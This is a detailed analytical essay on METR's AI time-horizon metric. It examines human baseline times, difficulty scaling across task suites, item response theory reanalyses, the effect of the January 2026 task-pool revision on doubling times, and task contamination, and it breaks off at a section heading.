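From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The two shortest SWE-bench horizons are shorter than the time assigned to any task in the benchmark, so they come from extrapolating the fitted curve below the data.

To check the guesses, METR had contractors do six of the tasks. Four tasks from the under-15-minute range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, which is more than eight times the assigned 3.9 minutes. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour range took between two and three hours, close to the assigned two hours. The guesses were about right for the harder tasks but much too low for the easy ones, at least for a contractor new to the code. Longer times for the easy tasks would raise the horizons of the weaker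 AIs and slow the trend.

Six tasks are too few to show how much of the gap between 70 and 143 days comes from timing, especially since the tasks also differ. But as in the pull-request experiment, switching from people who know the code to people who don't increased the times for short tasks by a much larger factor than for longer ones.

### Does an error in human time change the trend?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the harshest case against the baselines. METR recruited the contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and got only about three successful attempts per HCAST task, many by the same people. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed. Witkin adds that the contractors often lacked relevant expertise, and he treats the pull-request experiment as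 near-certain proof that the human times are too long.

The sample is small, and Barry's noise figures confirm that individual times are unreliable. It is harder to tell whether the times are too long or too short. Hourly pay may have slowed the people who finished, and lack of familiarity probably did. But the contractors averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think they were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the human times shorter. The pay rates aren't enough to work out the net effect; METR would have to time a different group of people on the same tasks under a different pay scheme.

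Defenders of the graph often reply that the trend holds even if all the human times are wrong by the same factor. The arithmetic is correct. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, but the time it takes horizons to double stays the same, so forecasts change only a little. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, which starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, AIs would reach a horizon of one month of work about 4.8 years after o1. Halving all the horizons would add 0.6 years to this, and a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

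Witkin replies that the errors differ by task length. Experts might finish the long tasks in far less time, but the times for very short tasks can't fall by much. The real range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and progress would be slower than the graph suggests. The two small experiments that used people who knew the code, or guesses about their times, suggest the opposite, because times fell most on the short tasks. But neither experiment compared the groups on tasks as long as eight hours, where METR has the fewest measurements.

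An uneven error in the human times matters less when the trend covers a wider range of task lengths. METR's January 2026 horizons run from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 13.2 doublings. If the human times were right at the bottom and became steadily more inflated, until they were three times too long at the top, correcting them would leave about 11.6 doublings and lengthen METR's long-run doubling time from 196 days to 223. Kwa likewise argues that the huge range of task lengths protects the long-run trend from errors of this kind.

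The trend since 2023 is more sensitive to such an error. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1.1 doubled about 6.5 times, or once every 131 days. If the same threefold error built up over this shorter range, 4.9 doublings would remain, and the doubling time would be about 173 days. If instead the human times were three times too long for the short tasks and right for the long ones, as reading overhead might suggest in an extreme case, the doubling time would be about 105 days.

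Kwa reports a similar warning from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if its estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

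## Does one difficulty scale fit every suite?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that human time measures difficulty in the same way for a three-second question as for an eight-hour research problem. To support this, Kwa and colleagues (2025) plotted each task's success rate, averaged over all the AIs, against the logarithm of its human time. A straight line through the points has an R² of 0.83, so it accounts for 83% of the variation in success rates. But when the points come from several suites, R² can be this high even if human time is unrelated to success within every suite.

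### How pooling can create a relation

Here are ten invented tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Human time | log₂ of minutes | Success rates of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.75 seconds | −4 | 0.85 and 0.95 |
| A | 15 seconds | −2 | 0.85 and 0.95 |
| B | 16 minutes | 4 | 0.40 and 0.50 |
| B | 64 minutes | 6 | 0.40 and 0.50 |
| C | 512 minutes | 9 | 0.05 and 0.15 |

In suites A and B, tasks that take four times as long have exactly the same success rates. In suite C, both tasks take the same time. So human time explains nothing inside any suite. For the ten tasks together, though, the mean of the log times is 2.6, the mean success rate is 0.56, and

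R² = 14.56² / (238.4 × 0.959) ≈ 0.93

The figure 14.56 is the sum, across tasks, of each task's difference from the mean log time multiplied by its difference from the mean success rate, with the minus sign dropped. The figures in the denominator are the sums of the squared differences for log time and for success rate.

The fitted line drops by about six percentage points per doubling of human time. It predicts that the success rate in suite B is 12 points lower on the 64-minute tasks than on the 16-minute tasks, but the two rates are the same. The suite a task belongs to would by itself account for 97% of the variation, more than human time does. Differences between the suites in format, subject or scoring could be mistaken for an effect of human time, because the suites also differ in task length.

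### The relation inside METR's suites

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader recalculated R² for each of METR's suites and got 0.27 for SWAA, 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. All three are far below 0.83, as we would expect if METR's pool were like the invented one. But each suite covers a narrower range of times than the pool does, so R² would be lower within each suite even if human time mattered equally in all of them.

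RE-Bench is the extreme case. Its task times differ slightly in the data, but they all cluster around eight hours, so the 0.01 figure is no evidence either way.

For the other two suites, the effect of a narrow range can be estimated. If success falls by b with each doubling, the log times have variance V, and everything else that affects success adds a variance of s², then

R² = b²V / (b²V + s²)

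A narrower range makes V smaller, so R² falls even though b and s stay the same. METR's line has a b of about 0.07. The whole pool of tasks runs from one second to 30 hours, SWAA from one to 30 seconds, and HCAST from one minute to 30 hours. If tasks were spread evenly over these ranges on the logarithmic scale and s were the same in every suite, a pooled R² of 0.83 would imply an R² of about 0.30 for SWAA and about 0.67 for HCAST. The narrower range could therefore explain all of SWAA's low figure but only part of HCAST's. The calculation is rough because real tasks are not evenly spread and s probably differs between suites.

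The slope is a better test than R², because a narrow range doesn't by itself make the slope smaller. The slope inside each suite is zero in the invented example, but not in METR's data. A commenter who reran the analysis found that success fell by 7.2 percentage points per doubling of task time in the whole pool and by 7.7 points in HCAST alone. R² was 0.48 for HCAST alone, the same as the other reader's, and 0.51 for HCAST and RE-Bench together. A rank correlation, which requires only that success falls as time rises, not that it falls in a straight line, gave nearly the same result. These findings contradict the post *How to game the METR plot*, which claimed that the straight line fits well only for SWAA and that a line through the longer tasks would look completely different.

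A member of METR's team replied in the same discussion that METR had built SWAA partly to widen the range. If AIs were no better at short tasks than at long ones, adding SWAA would have lowered R² instead of raising it. This is right, but AIs could also do better on SWAA because its questions are a different kind of task. The figure of about 0.5 is more relevant than 0.83 for judging recent AIs, which pass almost every SWAA task.

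The reader who calculated the three values also objected that adding more fields to a data-conversion task can double the time a person needs without making the task much harder for an AI. Even within HCAST, human time and difficulty for AIs might be related mainly because the longer tasks are of different kinds from the shorter ones. The reader also found that leaving out the 21 HCAST tasks with estimated human times lowered R² from 0.48 to 0.41. This may be because estimates are most common for long tasks, so leaving them out narrows the range of task lengths. It may also be because researchers tend to give higher estimates to tasks that look hard, and those may be hard for AIs too.

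### Where SWAA meets HCAST

The invented example most resembles METR's pool at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST, where Kwa and colleagues noted a jump in success rates. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 98% of its SWAA runs and 23% of its HCAST runs, and Claude 3 Opus passed 98% and 25%. Much of this difference is expected, because HCAST includes tasks that take many hours.

The commenter who reran the analysis for *How to game the METR plot* also fitted an S-shaped curve that could level off at any height. For the shortest tasks, the curve levelled off slightly above 100% with SWAA included and at about 70% without it. The commenter had a language model do the work and checked it only for plausibility, so these figures are rough. They suggest that nobody looking only at HCAST would have predicted near-perfect results on still shorter tasks.

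One likely cause is the format. SWAA uses a simple prompt and needs only a short answer, while HCAST requires an AI to operate tools through a scaffold. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-3 kept typing commands in the wrong notation after a reminder of the correct one. An AI that can't issue commands fails these tasks whether they take a minute or ten hours. Because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 failed nearly all their HCAST runs, averages that include them can't come close to 100% even on the shortest HCAST tasks.

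Differences in timing are a less likely cause of the jump. The human times for short HCAST tasks include reading time, so these tasks should be easier for an AI than their times suggest, which would make the jump smaller.

The pooled tasks can't show whether the two suites share a difficulty scale, because of the gap in task length between them. A direct test would need tasks of equal length in both formats, such as 45-second questions and 45-second command-line jobs. Without such a test, the curve across the gap depends on assuming a shared scale.

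### Estimating difficulty from the results

Researchers can estimate how hard tasks are for AIs without using human completion times. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that test designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The two estimates depend on each other, because a question is difficult if able test-takers tend to get it wrong, and a test-taker is able if they tend to get difficult questions right. The software therefore searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the right and wrong answers.

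In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success is

p = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. A common extension, the two-parameter model, also gives each question a discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. On a question with high discrimination, a small gain in ability turns likely failure into likely success. On one with a discrimination near zero, able and weak test-takers do about equally well.

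These scales have no natural unit or zero. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. METR's method avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as its difficulty, so an AI's ability can be expressed as a time. It also gives each AI its own slope, whereas the two-parameter model gives each task its own. However, METR's method can't identify a task that is much harder for AIs than the human time suggests.

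A single difficulty per task makes sense only if the same tasks are hard for different AIs. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between the success rates of pairs of AIs across the tasks. Much of that correlation arises because AIs generally pass short tasks and fail long ones.

To allow for this, they took the difference between each AI's success rate on a task and the rate predicted from its own horizon, then divided it by the predicted rate. The average correlation of these deviations between AIs was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for the plain success rates in the same part of the paper. Tasks thus have some difficulty that is shared across AIs but not reflected in how long humans take. The size of the 0.38 correlation is hard to interpret, because dividing by the predicted rate gives most weight to surprising successes. An AI that passes half its runs on a task where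 the curve predicts 2% gets a deviation of +24, while one that fails every run on an easy task gets −1.

### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to check whether difficulty for AIs rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They fitted two models to METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Model 1 replaces the straight line with a flexible curve that never goes down, and uses the same curve for every AI. METR had earlier tried flexible curves without getting better predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve for each AI.

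Model 2 gives each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ of human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is the shared curve. The family effect allows a whole family of tasks, such as the crosswords, to be harder than their human times suggest, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also accounts for similarity between repeated runs by one AI on the same task. The fitting procedure estimates the difficulties and abilities, refits f to those estimates, and repeats.

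The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from about two to 30 minutes. On average, a 20-minute task in the pool is barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one. Since HCAST's range includes this stretch, its longer tasks probably account for most of the relation between time and success within HCAST.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both models on left-out task families, using the same test that had favored a shared slope. Both did better than the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures, which combine four ways of scoring predictions with three ways of weighting tasks. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual AIs, the difference is too small to distinguish from noise,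 and for the strongest AIs the methods give nearly the same curves. Accounting for the flat stretch therefore changes earlier horizon estimates more than the latest ones.

### What equal multiples mean

On METR's chart, the step from three minutes to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to five hours, because both multiply the time horizon by ten. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, the first step takes a much smaller gain in ability than the second.

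Suppose one AI passes 50% of four-minute tasks and 47% of 15-minute tasks, while another passes 53% and 50%. The second AI's horizon is almost four times as long, but its success rate is only three percentage points higher at either length. The horizon is similarly sensitive to success rates on the invented suite B. If those rates all rose by ten percentage points, the length at which success falls below 50% would move from under 16 minutes to over 64.

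If a developer's models improved steadily, their horizons would therefore grow quickly across the flat stretch and more slowly after it. This affects comparisons of doubling times from different periods. If the GPT-4 era covers the flat stretch and a later period doesn't, equal doubling times would mean that ability grew faster in the later period.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two charts alongside any set of horizons. One plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with the curve f. A steep curve means human time predicts difficulty well, and a change in steepness means equal multiples of the horizon are not comparable. They find that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's whole pool but poorly within the flat stretch.

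The other chart shows how the predicted success rate rises across AIs in order of release, with one line for each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours of human time. The lines for four minutes and 15 minutes are close together, so moving from a four-minute horizon to a 15-minute one changes little at any task length. METR's standard chart can't show this because it reduces each AI to a single point.

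The charts would be especially useful if METR added tasks longer than the current 30-hour limit. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising at the same rate. It could level off again, in which case a small improvement would add days to the horizon, or it could rise steeply and make real progress look like stagnation. They also limit what the charts are meant to test, taking for granted that the tasks represent real work, that human time means the same thing for every task, and that one ability per AI is enough.

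### What METR's plot may be measuring

Model 2 also estimates an ability for each AI, which need not be converted into a time. After Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Model 2's own time horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a very good chart of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are doubtful.

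Part of the reason lies in the arithmetic of the logistic curve. With a fixed slope shared by all AIs, the best-fitting horizon for an AI is the one that satisfies

Σ w × S = Σ w × p

with the same weights (w), observed pass rates (S) and predicted pass rates (p) as in METR's fit, summed over all tasks. In other words, the curve has to predict the right weighted total of passes. Two AIs that attempt the same tasks and have the same total get the same horizon, even if one of them passed only the long tasks and the other only the short ones. In a simple Rasch model, ability depends on the total in the same way.

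*How to game the METR plot* reproduced METR's exponential trend using only each AI's overall accuracy, the lengths of the tasks and a constant slope of 0.7. It concluded that horizons might add little to ordinary accuracy. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, largely agreed that the trend appears because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the AIs' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. The employee added that AIs consistently do worse on longer tasks, which makes it reasonable to describe their results with one number.

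That reply is convincing for the pool as a whole. But the near-perfect match between horizons and abilities doesn't show that METR chose representative tasks, since both come from the same runs on the same 228 tasks. If the pool were unrepresentative, horizons and abilities could match just as closely and both be misleading.

### Fitting difficulty first

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) went further and used estimated difficulties to predict human times. They combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional tasks from 44 occupations) and Cybench (cybersecurity contests). They counted a METR task as passed if the AI succeeded in at least half of its runs, and fitted a two-parameter model to all the results without using human times. They then fitted a straight line between the difficulty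 of METR's tasks and the logarithm of their human times.

The line has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. Like METR's 0.83, this R² is calculated across SWAA, HCAST and RE-Bench together, so it has the same weakness. A straight line can also fit this well overall and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

Predictions for benchmarks outside the calibration are a stronger test. On Cybench, Liu and colleagues' predicted times correlated with the times in which people first solved the problems with an R² of 0.45, and 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the actual time. They tested only problems that at least one AI had solved, which excludes the hardest ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose in the right order across the annotators' four time ranges and matched those ranges better than estimates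 from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. But METR has timed a few of the easiest SWE-bench tasks, and if those times are typical, correct predictions on METR's scale would often be longer than the annotators' guesses.

Liu and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's seven. This is only partly the independent validation they describe, because the scale comes from METR's tasks and human times, and their argument for expecting a straight line assumes METR's exponential trend. The horizon lengths also differ. They put the best AI in their data at roughly two hours and rank Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, whereas METR estimated nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 on the original pool.

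Their results also show that tasks can share a difficulty scale without responding to ability in the same way. Success fell much more steeply with predicted human time on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench and GDPval. The latter two have lower discriminations, so the same gain in ability raises success on them by less. If an AI has a 50% chance on a GDPval task and on an HCAST task of equal estimated difficulty, a better AI may be close to certain of passing the HCAST task but still often fail the GDPval task. GDPval's discrimination may be lower partly because an AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the answers, since inconsistent marking would reduce the measured difference between strong and weak AIs.

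## How far does the choice of tasks change the result?

The most direct evidence of how much a time horizon depends on its tasks comes from January 2026, when METR changed its task pool and measured some of the same AIs again. The AIs had not changed, so any difference in their horizons came from the tasks, from new test software METR introduced at the same time, or from chance variation between runs.

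### The same AIs on a different pool

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed 53 of the tasks it kept. Of those 53, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, less than half, were unchanged. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 AIs, because some of the others were no longer available and the rest had been too far behind the best AIs of their time to affect the trend. Its comparison gives both the old and new horizons for seven of the 14.

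| AI | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

On the new task pool, the measured horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell and those of all five newer AIs rose. This raised the measured growth in horizon from the first GPT-4, in 2023, to Claude Opus 4.5 from about 54-fold to about 91-fold. On a logarithmic scale, roughly four fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4's lower horizon and the rest from Claude Opus 4.5's higher one.

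GPT-4's fall is less dramatic than it looks in percentage terms. Its horizons lie between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans longer are hardly more difficult for AIs. In that range, a few extra failures can halve a horizon. The same sensitivity may explain why the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version on the old pool but only 3% longer on the new one.

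### Separating the tasks from the software

METR had been running its tests on Vivaria, a system it built in 2023. For TH1.1 it moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much the move affected results, METR ran three AIs on both task pools with both systems.

| AI | TH1, Vivaria | TH1, Inspect | TH1.1, Vivaria | TH1.1, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
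| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

The choice of software makes almost no difference on the new tasks, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria on the old ones. Even so, changing only the tasks lowers GPT-4o's horizon and raises o3's, whichever software is used. The change of software also can't explain the 35% fall in the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with the old software.

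METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation between runs caused most of the changes, and the evidence supports this. The random variation is not small, though, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon went from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect on the same TH1 tasks, even though its scores on the two systems did not differ significantly.

### What happened to the trend

METR estimated the doubling time over three periods.

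| AIs released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely moved, partly because of how METR calculated it. The earliest points have the most influence on the slope of a long trend line, and METR used the same three early points for both lines. GPT-4 falls near the middle of the period, so lowering its horizon affects how well a straight line fits the points more than it affects the slope. METR reports that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well. In the trend since 2023, GPT-4 is the starting point, so the same change makes the line clearly steeper.

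METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, but the doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher. At that rate, horizons grow 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold. The two trend lines also use slightly different sets of AIs, so the new tasks may not account for all of the difference.

Switching from the TH1 edition of METR's task pool to TH1.1 brings a forecast forward by about half a year, even though the AIs are the same. If horizons grew from Claude Opus 4.5's TH1 estimate at the TH1 rate since 2023, they would reach a month of work (167 hours) about 2.3 years after that model's release. With the TH1.1 estimate and rate, it would take about 1.8 years.

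The old pool already gave a doubling time of 109 days for AIs released since 2024, which is about tenfold growth a year. Most of the difference between that rate and the older long-run trend comes from using a shorter, more recent period. Some readers still took the revision as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post, called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant part of the update.

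### Is the slope more certain than the level?

Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon because they expect an unusually easy or hard pool of tasks to shift every AI's horizon in the same direction.

The January revision did not change all horizons in the same way, possibly because a task is most informative about AIs that have a moderate chance of passing it. Suppose some of the new ten-minute tasks are hard for their length. GPT-4 fails them and its horizon shrinks, while GPT-5 still passes them. If some of the new eight-hour tasks are easy for their length, GPT-5's horizon grows, while GPT-4 fails them as expected. AIs of similar ability share these errors, but AIs two years apart do not, so the errors can change the slope.

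Changing the task pool sometimes changed the horizons of AIs of similar ability by different proportions. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old pool and 1.5 times on the new one. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, says the error bars for comparing two AIs are a bit smaller than those for each AI alone, but that it makes little sense to care whether a new AI is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

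*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times and gives more support to METR's argument. It carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results and tried several other ways of handling them. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The data needed to test whether METR's stronger baseliners did the harder tasks were not available, and if they did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

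These variations changed only the times attached to the tasks. METR's revision changed the tasks themselves, and the doubling time since 2023 moved by 21%. So the slope does seem more certain than the level over the full period since 2019, because horizons doubled about 13 times and an error of one doubling at either end would change the slope only a little. The slope over two or three years is much less certain, and people use the recent slope to argue that progress has sped up.

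### Leaving out the shortest tasks

Kwa and colleagues also tested the trend by removing SWAA, the suite of tasks that take seconds. On the remaining tasks, horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than on the full pool in 2019–2025. Kwa and colleagues took this to mean that the two trends agree.

Whether a 20% difference in growth rate counts as agreement depends on what the estimate is used for. Their doubling time for 2019–2025 was 207 days, so growth 20% faster means doubling about every 172 days. Extending the faster trend back four years from GPT-4 to GPT-2 would give GPT-2 a horizon about 2.7 times shorter, or 0.7 seconds instead of two. That is quite close for a projection across more than seven doublings. But when METR compared TH1 with TH1.1, it treated a difference of about this size as a real change of pace.

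The test also changes both the tasks and the period. With SWAA still in the pool, growth on TH1 was about 18% faster since 2023 than since 2019. Most of the 20% therefore probably reflects faster recent progress, and removing SWAA may have changed very little. This is good evidence that the recent trend does not depend on SWAA's three-second questions about file names.

The test can't confirm the early part of the trend, because without SWAA there is almost nothing to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 with. The 2019–2025 line also includes the 2023–2025 AIs, so the two trends would tend to agree anyway. Kwa concedes that the error bars are extremely wide without SWAA, and that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy benchmarks from outside software, such as GSM8K. Kwa considers this acceptable because the slope would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. If we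 compare only GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, those two values give about 15.2 and 12.6 doublings, a difference of a fifth. The difference would be smaller for a line fitted to the AIs in between as well. Kwa's claim holds for a rough long-run rate, but not for deciding whether progress later sped up by 20%.

### What the error bars cover

METR calculates its 95% intervals by resampling from its existing pool of tasks, to estimate how much a model's time horizon would vary if it drew another pool of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.5's TH1 interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours, and Kwa wrote that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5 hours.

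METR notes that TH1.1's doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR also points out that the interval applies to an entirely new set of tasks, and the two pools overlap substantially. Since changing only some of the tasks moved the estimate to just inside the edge of the interval, the shift suggests more than chance in the selection of tasks, although the different sets of AIs and the new software may have contributed.

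In the March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry calls the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty and says the intervals already account for it, often with a factor of two in each direction. That is right for the kinds of task already in the pool, but the intervals come from redrawing the same 228 tasks, so they can't show how much the result would change with other kinds. According to Kwa, when METR applied its method to visual computer use, where an AI has to work from what is on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

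The choice of tasks can change the result a lot, even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under METR's formula, those two rates imply a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. Months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own set of tasks. The comparison is very rough, because the AIs, the scoring and the people behind the time estimates all differ. Success rates inside OpenAI also varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

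### Why a few long tasks matter so much

The standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

if the AI either always passes or always fails each task. In practice, AIs have mixed results on some tasks, which makes the error somewhat smaller. At a 50% success rate, the formula gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points for the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and about nine for the 31 in TH1.1. Running each task more often would not help much, and halving the nine points would take about 124 long tasks.

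A change of a few percentage points in success on the long tasks shifts the horizon by many hours. With a slope of 0.6, roughly what the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies, a nine-point change multiplies or divides the horizon by about 1.8, and a 13-point change does so by about 2.5. The real uncertainty could be smaller, because shorter tasks also help determine the curve, or larger, because tasks from the same family are not independent. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench problems.

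The added long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally but still judged that her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too cautious. She had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Even if nobody can measure the difference in hours, an AI that passes most of the longest tasks is clearly better than one that fails most of them.

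METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the enlarged pool nearly saturated. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report by the technology site The Decoder, gives the model's interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and says only five of the 228 tasks are as long as 16 hours. By the same formula, five independent tasks give a standard error of about 22 points. This is the practical reason METR warns about measurements above 16 hours.

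Measuring horizons at higher success rates would take far more tasks. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need around 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than TH1.1 has in total. Very few of those tasks could be broken, because if 2% were, even a perfect AI would score 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### The November 2026 tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, reports METR's latest evaluations of public AIs, which go beyond TH1.1. The update includes a new time-horizon plot and adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.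 The 16-hour limit therefore applies to TH1.1 and not necessarily to the new tasks. Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but relying on estimated times creates the same problem that TH1.1 had with its longest tasks.

Some of the new work is not scored automatically. METR asked AIs to design evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks this hard to verify.

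A new task pool also makes it easy to mistake a change of tasks for progress. Comparing GPT-5's horizon on TH1 with Claude Opus 4.5's on TH1.1 shows a 2.3-fold improvement in under four months, but the improvement is 1.5-fold when both horizons come from TH1.1. METR could avoid the same mistake with the November tasks by running older AIs on them too.

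## Does it matter where tasks come from and who has seen them?

An AI can pass a task by doing the work or by recalling an answer from its training data, and a scoring program usually can't distinguish the two. The presence of test tasks or their solutions in training data is called contamination. Contamination is hard to account for in a pooled measure because some suites consist of unpublished tasks while others draw on material that has been on the web for years.

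### What a task's record should contain

A task's provenance is its history. A useful record of it gives the task's author, source material and purpose. It also lists, with dates, any later corrections and who has been able to see the task and its solution.

One HCAST task shows why these details matter, since its text and listed time don't reveal its history. abstractapplic, an outside contributor, created it in April 2024, so AIs trained before then can't have seen it. METR labels it fully private, but abstractapplic points out that METR couldn't be sure whether a contributor had reused the ideas elsewhere or posted a solution. Nobody ever completed the task under timed conditions, so its human time relies mainly on hours reported by a playtester whom abstractapplic recruited. Both earned more if the reported time was longer. abstractapplic reports having been honest and trusts the playtester,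 but METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one, when the hard version should take longer.

### Three counts of exposed tasks

METR gives each HCAST task a privacy label. "Fully private" means that only METR has seen and used the task. "Public problem" means that the problem is online but the solution is not, and "public solution" means that both are online. METR has a separate label for public solutions that seem especially easy for an AI to memorize, but the table below counts these tasks as public solutions.

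Thomas Kwa of METR replied to abstractapplic with the number of tasks with each label in TH1. Witkin separately estimated these numbers by looking up the labels of whole task families, and could confirm 35 of the 46 in the pool. METR published a third count, for TH1.1, in March 2026.

| Count | What it covers | Public solution | Public problem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 91 HCAST tasks in TH1 | 35 (38%) | 22 (24%) |
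| Witkin | 35 HCAST families in TH1 | 11 (31%) | 10 (29%) |
| METR | 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1 | 28 (18%) | not given |

Witkin concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of contamination. The share is 60% in the families Witkin checked and 63% according to Kwa's labels. METR's figure is much lower. Including one of the 66 SWAA tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks, METR counts 34 of the 228 tasks in the pool as public, or 15%.

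The change from TH1 to TH1.1 probably doesn't explain the gap. According to Witkin, 64 tasks in the full HCAST suite have public solutions. METR left 32 to 38 HCAST tasks out of TH1.1, depending on whether the HCAST group still includes six tasks from elsewhere. For the count to fall from 64 to 28 under the same definition, 36 of the omitted tasks would need to have public solutions, which is very unlikely.

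METR was probably counting only the tasks it published itself. It says every public listing includes a request not to train on the examples, and a stranger's blog post explaining how to solve an old cybersecurity contest would carry no such request. The privacy labels seem to cover both METR's own listings and solutions posted by others. If so, the count based on those labels is the better guide to how many answers an AI could have learned, though it is an upper limit, since an AI may not have memorized every solution that is online.

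"Public" can also mean different things for different suites. METR wrote the RE-Bench problems itself and stores the solutions in compressed files so that web crawlers won't collect them. Megan Kinniment of METR says the organization asks people to report any uncompressed copies they find.

### How uneven exposure can distort a trend

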